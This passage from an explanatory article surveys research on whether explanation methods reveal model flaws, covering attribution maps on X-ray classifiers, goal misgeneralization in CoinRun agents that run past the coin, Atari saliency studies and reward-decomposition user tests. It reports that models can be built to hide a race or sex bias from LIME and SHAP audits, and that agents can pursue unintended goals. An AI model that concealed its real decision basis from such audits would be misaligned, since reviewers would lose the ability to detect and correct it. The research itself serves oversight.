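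They then measured how closely each attribution map matched an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. On their scale, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Attribution method | Flawed model, tag | Flawed model, blur | Sound model, tag in picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
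| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a picture, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. All four methods picked out the tag fairly well and the blur badly. The last column shows false alarms. The sound model ignored the tag, yet its maps highlighted it almost as strongly. Guided backpropagation did best at finding the tag, but in a 2018 test its maps had not changed at all when the model's weights were randomized, so its success here is weak evidence that its maps are faithful.

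The maps in the table come from pictures that contain the signal. To imitate a person who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues also compared flawed and sound models on pictures without it. The similarity between the two models' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the flaw. On their own scale, 0.35 is a weak similarity, so the maps did differ. But two sound models trained separately may also produce different maps, and a person with only one model has no second map to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may detect unknown flaws, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation methods on this task.

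Whether a person sees the flaw therefore depends largely on which pictures they happen to inspect. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, ten chosen at random will include at least one tag about 89% of the time. If a flaw appears in one picture in a hundred, ten random pictures will include it about 10% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested methods that do not produce maps, including TCAV, which uses the values in the network's hidden layers. The user collects pictures that share a concept, such as "hospital tag", and trains a linear classifier to separate their hidden values from those of other pictures. This gives a direction in the layer that represents the concept, and TCAV measures how strongly the output for a class responds to movement in that direction. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and it raised fewer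 false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not indicate a flaw.

A related method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments to find concepts, so the user doesn't have to think of them. The cutting step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

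Influence functions, the third type of explanation, rank the training pictures by their effect on the model's error for a given test picture. When the test picture had a tag, more of a flawed model's top-ranked training pictures had tags. More of them also came from the correct class, which could reassure someone who was not thinking about tags.

### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the model's predictions, with no explanation, a comparison the husky experiment lacked. The table shows the median answers.

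| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the flawed model, though the explanations did lower its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. For influence functions, this drop didn't show that people had noticed the flaw, because they also gave the sound model a 3. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed model. One plausible reason is that TCAV scores a named concept, whereas with a map people have to work out what the highlighted area means.

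These results don't contradict the husky experiment, where experts saw a visible flaw in half of the pictures. The later study is better evidence about less favourable conditions, though it covers only image classifiers and a few methods. Given its results, a certifier who asks for saliency maps should also give reviewers a list of suspected flaws and pictures that contain them.

A developer who wants to hide a bias may mislead even a careful reviewer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided by race or sex alone, yet LIME and another attribution method, SHAP, mostly ranked harmless features as the most important. A harmless-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased when its supplier has a reason to conceal a bias.

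### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better maps might seem to be the remedy. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for one important family of methods there is a limit. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients, and its members share two properties:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a black picture or the training data. In symbols, Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where φⱼ is the attribution of feature j and X is drawn from the baseline.
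- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

A model with one feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that the feature's value is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. Here are four invented models, each made of straight lines through the points given, with the last line continuing beyond 1:

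| Model | f(0) | f(0.5) | f(1) | Attribution | Output if the feature rises above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays the same |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Rises |

Models A, B and C have the same attribution, but each responds differently when the feature increases. Models A and D are identical from 0.5 upwards but have different attributions. A person who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, or whether the model currently responds to the feature at all.

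Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of features. Suppose that someone uses an attribution to decide whether a model responds to small changes in a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each measured on the model for which the test does worst. The theorem says that

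sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The second is that the class of possible models includes models that behave in a given way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet both assumptions. Simple linear models do not meet the second, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

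The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may produce better-behaved models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but no better than guessing on the images. The image result is less relevant to the snow case than it may appear, because the features were individual pixels, and it isn't useful to know whether a classifier depends on one pixel of snow. The theorem also does not cover LIME.

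A simple alternative is to change the suspected feature many times and watch the output. For a suspected watermark of ten pixels, and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that depend on the watermark, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works for someone who already suspects the watermark but cannot be used to test every possible set of pixels.

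### When the wrong cue and the right one go together

Spurious correlations raise a further problem because the wrong cue and the right one occur together in the training data. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead of single features and proves a positive result for that approach.

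Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, in a 2026 opinion piece also titled *Explainable AI*, warn that attribution maps can give a false sense of understanding and ask for measures of both faithfulness and stability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a software-checked formal proof, argues that an explanation cannot always be both faithful and stable. When features are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. If wolves and snow always appear together, one training run may produce a model that uses the fur and another a model that uses the snow. A ranking of features that stays the same for both models must then be wrong about at least one of them. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave some features unranked.

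Faithfulness matters more to a certifier, who needs to know what this particular model does. But a faithful explanation approved for one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if the developer retrains the model on the same data and it scores just as well.

### Looking for the flaw in the data

Some researchers look for shortcuts in the data, before there is a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each respond to one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a "detective" for sharpness can separate the COVID-19 X-rays in a collection from the others, sharpness is a shortcut that any model trained on the collection could learn. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated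 by medical professionals. This is a real improvement on the attribution maps and TCAV, which had missed background blur, a property close to sharpness.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large X-ray collections and suggests a subset for people to review. Its developers note that adding data does not necessarily prevent a model from learning shortcuts.

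Such checks cover only the properties somebody thought to include, and a clean collection can cause problems when a developer combines it with another. BIMCV, a Spanish collection, was one of the three without sharpness or contrast shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues had taken positive X-rays from BIMCV's COVID-19 data and negative ones from another collection in the same region, expecting few spurious differences. Networks trained on this combination again did well on X-rays from those sources and poorly on others.

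## Video-game agents that learned the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The coin and the end of the level had coincided in training, as wolves and snow had in the training photos for the husky-and-wolf classifier.

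### Good play towards the wrong goal

The coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else gives any reward. A program generated 100,000 levels with different layouts, so the agents had to learn to deal with obstacles in general and couldn't memorise a few routes. The training method uses an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a value function that guides the actor's training. Both work from the pixels on the screen.

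Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. One is capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck, and the other is goal misgeneralization, where it acts competently but towards something other than the reward. The CoinRun agents still dodged enemies and jumped over gaps when the coin had moved. The reward was correct, but on every training level going right earned the same reward as getting the coin, so nothing in training favoured the coin.

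As a baseline, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see the coin and could only hit it by accident. The trained agents missed it somewhat less often, so the coin had some influence on them. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Snow occupies part of the photograph, but no patch of the screen corresponds to the direction "right", so the researchers had to experiment to find out what the agents were heading for. To test whether it was the wall at the end of the level, they made that wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which suggests that the actor had learned "move right".

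The critic had learned something different from the actor. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell once it had passed through. Attribution maps of the critic highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. From the maps alone, Langosco and colleagues concluded only that the wall seemed more important, since the coin might matter too. Someone who took these maps as an account of the agent's goal would have named the wall, even though the actor ran through it.

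*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about SHAP-style attribution in general. It can explain a value function's predictions, but not the agent's behavior or performance. When applied to a policy, it explains the agent's decisions but still not its performance.

### A corridor with two possible goals

Explaining the actor directly would avoid the confusion with the critic, but a map of one frame can still fail to reveal the goal. Take an invented corridor of seven squares in a row, with a wall beyond the seventh. The agent stands on square 4 and can step left or right. In training, the coin is always on square 7. Two policies set the probability of stepping right as follows, and each then takes the more probable step:

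- **Coin-seeking policy:** P(right) = 0.5 + 0.2c + 0.2w − 0.6d
- **Wall-seeking policy:** P(right) = 0.5 + 0.2c + 0.2w

The variable c is 1 if there is a coin in view to the agent's right, w is 1 if there is a wall in view to its right, and d is 1 if there is a coin in view to its left. Otherwise they are 0. Both policies use both objects because, when either the coin or the wall is hidden, the other is an equally good clue to where it must be.

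| Frame | Coin-seeking: P(right) | Wall-seeking: P(right) |
|---|---|---|
| Training frame, coin on square 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin hidden | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wall hidden | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coin and wall hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any empty square hidden | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Coin moved to square 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Hiding the coin or the wall lowers the probability by 0.2 under both policies, so any method that hides or blurs parts of the training frame will draw the same map for both. A gradient map also fails to distinguish them if d stays at exactly 0 until something on the left looks like a coin, because slightly changing an empty square doesn't make it look like one. Watching the agent finish the level doesn't distinguish them either, because both policies take three steps and collect the coin on the third. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

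Moving the coin to square 2 makes the two policies behave differently. The coin-seeking policy turns round and reaches the coin in two steps, for a return of 9, while the wall-seeking policy walks to the wall and earns nothing. The maps of the training frame were faithful, because both policies do respond equally strongly to the coin and the wall. But the maps describe only how the policies respond when parts of that one frame are removed, and the two goals differ only in frames where the coin is somewhere else.

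### Planted hint pixels

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) came closest to repeating the husky experiment with agents. It used old Atari console games, as have most experiments with saliency maps on agents, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Their method blurs a small area of the current frame and measures how much the policy changes. They preferred a blur to LIME's grey patches because a patch of constant colour adds edges that were not in the picture. The altered frame is

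Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is strongest at the point (i, j) and fades to zero around it, so the result is blurred near that point and sharp elsewhere. The saliency of the point is

S = ½ Σ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²,

where uₐ is the network's raw score for action a, before it converts the scores into probabilities, and u′ₐ is the score after blurring. Repeating this for one point in every five, across and down an 80 × 80 frame, takes 256 runs of the network. A similar formula with the critic's estimate gives a map for the critic.

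Suppose that the scores for three actions are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and that blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 1.5 and −1.0. Then S = ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the preferred action switches from the first to the second. If the scores had changed to 3.0, −0.5 and −1.0, S would also be 1, but the first action would only have become more likely. Adding 1 to all three original scores gives S = 1.5 but doesn't change the probabilities. The map therefore shows where a blur changes the scores, but not which action the blurred information had favoured. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

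To create a known flaw, the researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded an expert agent's most likely move. One set of agents learned to copy the expert with these hints available. Control agents learned with random hints, so they had to use the game itself. After training, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested.

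Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. One agent relied on the hints and the other was a control. The students watched the videos first without saliency maps and then with them, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency |
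|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Agent using the hints | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The students also said what each agent mainly looked at. For the flawed agent, most chose the ball before seeing the maps, and 21 chose the hint pixels afterwards.

This design improves on the husky experiment because the students had a sound agent to compare with the flawed one. Like that experiment, it had no control group. By the same calculation as for the husky participants, the probability that chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one from 11 to 18 is between 1 in 64 and 1 in 4, depending on how many students changed their answers in each direction. The students' comments make chance a less likely explanation, since many said they switched because the first agent was watching "the green dots". Even with the maps, 13 of the 31 did not pick the control agent.

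The flawed agents were also more like the husky classifier than like the CoinRun agents. They had learned from frames labelled with the expert's move, and the bad cue was visible in every frame but was not part of the game. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, and that they had inserted the cue themselves.

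Their interpretations of ordinary agents are less well supported. Their agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, won over 95% of its games, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent could not return. While the agent set up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves against one predictable opponent and was not robust. That may be right, but the agent's network had a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that remembers where the ball just was has little need to see it now, and would produce a similar map. Changing the opponent or the path of the ball would have been a better test.

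### Checking the stories by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers ran tests of this kind. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. All 46 treated a highlighted area as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence. Some claims could hardly have been tested, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

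To make such claims testable, they propose a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent this, which results in that behaviour. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. They use Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object. Blurring or hiding pixels, by contrast, produces pictures that the game could never show and may push the network into situations where its output means little.

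The first claim, a famous one, was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim at tunnels. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it to bounce around behind the bricks, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. If the claim is right, a tunnel in a different place should be just as salient. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, but the highlight did not reappear on the mirrored tunnel, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient in one direction and more salient in the other. The highlight depended on location and may not have reflected any general concept of a tunnel.

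The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character, so perhaps the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every so often, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned fewer points under every change, mostly because it died earlier, and the size of the drop varied. Yet the score's saliency over time was almost the same as in normal play. The displayed score clearly affected the agent, but the score's saliency didn't indicate how much a change would hurt the agent's performance.

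The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance and its saliency were at most weakly related, and moving enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency. In this case, recording the numbers was enough to show that an observer had seen a pattern that was not there.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but do not explain it. Their evidence comes from two games and one training method. The maps may have been faithful, since a network that responds strongly to a gap on one side of the wall and weakly to a gap on the other should produce different maps. The mistake was to call the highlighted area a "tunnel", a name that covered more cases than the network had learned. The name "snow" was safer because the husky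 researchers had chosen the training pictures themselves.

### Looking inside a CoinRun network

A more thorough approach is to find out which objects the network detects. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) for a network they had trained on the original version of CoinRun. They grouped the values in one hidden layer into a few features and looked at the patches of screen that each feature responded to most. One responded to coins, others to buzzsaws (stationary blades that kill the character) and others to enemies moving left. For any frame, they could then calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate of success.

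This sometimes explained the network's mistakes. At one point its estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and the network responded to it as if it were a coin. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the crouching character set off the feature for buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues tested their labels by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

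| Version of the network | Failures from buzzsaws | From enemies moving left | From enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving-enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits had the effects expected from the labels, which is much stronger evidence than a map that looks right. But the account was incomplete. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels, compared with 12.76% for the edited agent. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

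An agent whose network has a feature that detects coins may not be pursuing coins. Hilton and colleagues noticed that some attributions had the wrong sign, and they suggest this happens because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network can produce that rise by adding 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall. Training doesn't favor either split, so the split is poor evidence of what the agent would do if the coin were elsewhere.

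They also propose that a network tends to develop features people can interpret when its training is varied enough, which they call the "diversity hypothesis". Two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable after training on 100 levels, compared with 70% to 96% after training on 100,000. They call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and these judgements subjective. The levels varied in layout, and the interpretable features concerned layout, but the coin was always at the end, so the variety did not help the network tell the coin from the end of the level.

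### What changes when the system acts

The husky case was easy to explain because it had one fixed input, regions that could be named, a known right answer, a single output with no consequences, and a visible flaw. These games also have parts that can be named, since coins, walls and enemies are as easy to name as snow, but the other four conditions fail wholly or partly.

An action's consequences come later, so the frame in which things go wrong may not contain the reason. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues traced step by step, the character was in mid-air when a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw. The agent steered too far right, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. A map of the collision would highlight the buzzsaw, but the agent made the decisive choice in an earlier frame, where the buzzsaw wasn't visible. People also find such chains of events hard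 to follow. *ACTER* (2024) reports a study in which non-experts saw car crashes in a highway simulation. Explanations that included alternative actions that could have prevented the crash did not help them find or correct the failure significantly better than explanations that only identified the actions responsible.

In a video game, more than one action is often right. The CoinRun agent that Hilton and colleagues studied had nine actions, three of which did nothing, so it had no reason to prefer one of those three over another. Labelling a husky "wolf" is plainly a mistake, but an odd move in a game may be as good as the expected one, or may lead to a reward 20 steps later. The agent also drew its moves at random from the policy's probabilities, so some of its failures were partly due to unlucky draws.

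The reason for an action may be in the agent's memory. Greydanus and colleagues reduced the values in their agents' memory by 1% and found that, in Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle, though they warn that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans in the internal values of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They altered those values and confirmed that the plans affected what the agent did. A map of the screen shows the boxes and walls, but it doesn't show a plan for moves the agent has not yet made.

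The reason may also be in the reward. Greydanus and colleagues saw that their Ms. Pacman agents, which often ran into ghosts, were not tracking them. They then checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught. The maps helped the researchers look in the right place, but no map of the screen could show the cause, which was in the game's scoring.

Finally, the frames in a recording of play depend on what the agent did. In the corridor, neither policy visits squares 1 to 3 during training when it starts from square 4. A reviewer looking through the horse pictures would soon have found the source tag, but a reviewer could sample a million frames from CoinRun's training levels without finding one in which the coin is not at the end of the level.

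### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

Most user studies ask participants to predict the agent's next action. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked them to identify the agent's goal instead. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people frames from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

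| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

People shown saliency maps did no better than guessing. Their most common answer was wrong for all four goals, and they most often mistook the agent that was trying to die for one that was eating dots. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with that agent, the only one with negative rewards. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Among people given the description of the next action, those who were more confident were less often right.

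The video did best, perhaps because it let people watch what the agent did next. But 53% is still low, given that the researchers had designed the four goals to produce visibly different play. The test was also easier than CoinRun in one respect, because participants chose from a list that included the true goal, and nobody would have listed "move right" for CoinRun before seeing an agent run past a coin.

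*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make saliency more systematic by measuring how an agent's maps change during training. It cites earlier work in which agents' maps came to resemble where human players look as the agents' scores improved. This resemblance is evidence only that the maps are plausible. A CoinRun agent could look at the coin as a person does on the training levels and still run past it elsewhere.

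Explanations are hard to check without a known right answer. Maier and colleagues address this by rebuilding the Atari console as a program whose every step is known and to which researchers can apply gradient methods. It reproduces the original exactly on 64 games. Researchers can use an explanation method to identify which part of the console produced a given pixel, then check whether the result is correct. This is a good way to find methods that fail, but it does not supply the right answer for a trained agent, whose weights remain opaque.

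### Predicting and preventing the wrong goal

The coin test exposed the problem only because someone thought to move the coin. Newer collections of modified games let researchers test many such changes. *HackAtari* (2024), for example, offers 50 variations on 16 Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used variations of this kind that make the games simpler. People cope with the simpler versions, but agents trained by several different methods scored much lower on them than on the originals. The drop shows that an agent relies on some shortcut, and an explanation may then help identify which one.

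*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether one can predict the wrong goal from an agent's training. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each, and then let them choose between pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. The choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a single score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would pick more often in about 90% of the other pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, so an agent's choices partly reflected a task it no longer had.

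Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. But in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, following colour rather than shape. The two results come from different mazes and objects, and together they suggest that a developer should not rely on a general rule about which cue an agent will pick up. Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from training history did well on their data, but all of that data comes from these small mazes.

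Another option is to change the training. Suppose that the coin is away from the wall in one training level in a thousand. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of its average reward, so training that maximises the average does little to correct it. But on that one level, the agent may lose all the reward. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the most reward it could have earned there and what it did earn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent trained to near-optimal average reward can still learn the wrong goal, while one that keeps its worst regret as low as possible cannot. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret. These methods also depend on the set of possible levels. If the designer's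 program can only put the coin beside the wall, always running right has no regret, so they would not correct it.

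## Strategy-game studies of explanations built for sequences of actions

A saliency map of one frame leaves out the future rewards that made an agent rank one action above another. Researchers have tried to supply that information by splitting the expected reward into parts, tracing an action's effects forward to a goal, collecting clips of important moments, or copying the network into rules that a person can follow. They have tested the first three methods on people, mostly with strategy games and Pac-Man. The explanations often helped, but not with every task, and they sometimes hindered people.

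### Splitting the expected reward into parts

A single action value does not show why an agent prefers one action to another. A racing agent might swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid an obstacle, and one couldn't tell which from its Q-values. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore keep the different kinds of reward apart during training. The designer names the parts, such as safety or energy, and the agent learns a separate value for each. The total is their sum:

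Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a).

To explain why the agent chose action A rather than action B, one subtracts B's values from A's, part by part: Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, A) − Qᵢ(s, B). This gives a contrastive explanation, with B as the foil. Here is an invented example:

| | Safety | Progress | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 8 | −3 | −1 | 4 |
| Action B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | +6 | −3 | −1 | +2 |

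A is ahead by 2, and safety is the only reason, since its advantage of 6 outweighs the combined cost of 4.

Three parts are easy to read, but some games have more than ten. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists only the decisive parts:

1. Add up the disadvantages of A. Here they come to 3 + 1 = 4.
2. Take A's advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds that total. Here safety is enough, because 6 is more than 4.
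3. Add up the chosen advantages except the smallest, and find the fewest disadvantages that exceed this sum. They show why every chosen advantage is necessary. With only one advantage the sum is 0, so progress, the larger disadvantage, is enough.

The short explanation is that A is safer but makes less progress. If safety were only +3 and a fourth part, comfort, were also +3, both advantages would be needed to outweigh the disadvantages, which total 4. Step 3 would then have to list both disadvantages, because progress alone equals the threshold of 3 but does not exceed it.

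### Wrong estimates and wrong rewards

The bars show why the agent chose A, because the agent chooses by these numbers. But the numbers are estimates of the future and can be wrong, so A may not be safer. If A's true safety value were 5 instead of 8, A would be worth 1 in total and B would be the better choice, but the chart would look just as clear.

Some training methods estimate the parts badly. An earlier method called HRA trains each part as if the agent will act for that part alone from then on. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues found an HRA agent standing directly below a treasure and pushing against a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure was the correct move, but it would have ended the game at once. The agent estimated its value for gold as if it would go on to fetch some, and its value for treasure as if it would also take it, so any move that kept the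 game going looked better than taking the treasure.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead train every part on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that the parts then converge to the correct values if a table stores a separate entry for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their networks came very close to the correct values in the grid world.

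The reward may also be at fault. In Lunar Lander, a rocket-landing game, a safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Designers add small "shaping" rewards to guide the training, such as points for being near the landing pad or moving slowly. The bars showed that these small rewards governed almost every decision, even near the pad, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most. A developer could use that finding to correct the reward.

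A chart cannot show a part of the reward that the designer left out. If the reward for a self-driving car has no term for comfort, the chart will have no bar for a rough ride. In CoinRun the only reward was for the coin, so an agent that runs past coins would have had a single bar labelled "coin". The CoinRun agents also had a separate actor to choose their moves, so splitting the critic's estimate would not necessarily have explained those moves. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to training methods with an actor and a critic, but its purpose is to help developers find out why learning fails.

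### Reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people

Juozapaitis and colleagues offered only case studies of how an expert might use the bars. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, reports a test of the bars on 124 people at Oregon State University. The researchers excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About 78% of the participants had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, in which players command armies without taking turns.

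Commercial strategy games allow so many actions that two people watching the same match may notice different decisions. Anderson and colleagues therefore built a simple game with 14 decision points. At each one, the agent's tank had to attack an object in one of the map's four quarters. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its allies.

One group of participants saw only the game and the score. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars for each possible attack, and a fourth saw both. To make the saliency maps, the researchers altered properties of objects, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering health by 30%, and measured how much each reward value changed. This avoided the meaningless pictures that come from hiding pixels, but it produced five maps for every bar.

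At each decision point, participants first predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw its choice, with whatever explanation their group received. After the last decision point, they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers graded the descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small additions for subtle points and small deductions for errors. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference in grades at least as large as the one observed.

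| Comparison of written descriptions | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| Both explanations against none | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

Participants who saw an explanation did better in all three comparisons. But when Anderson and colleagues compared each group with the group that had no explanation, only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better. They had also assigned explanations by session rather than by individual, while the calculation treats every participant as independent. If people in the same session resembled one another, the true probabilities are somewhat higher.

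Participants learned different things from reward bars and saliency maps. Of the 46 who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

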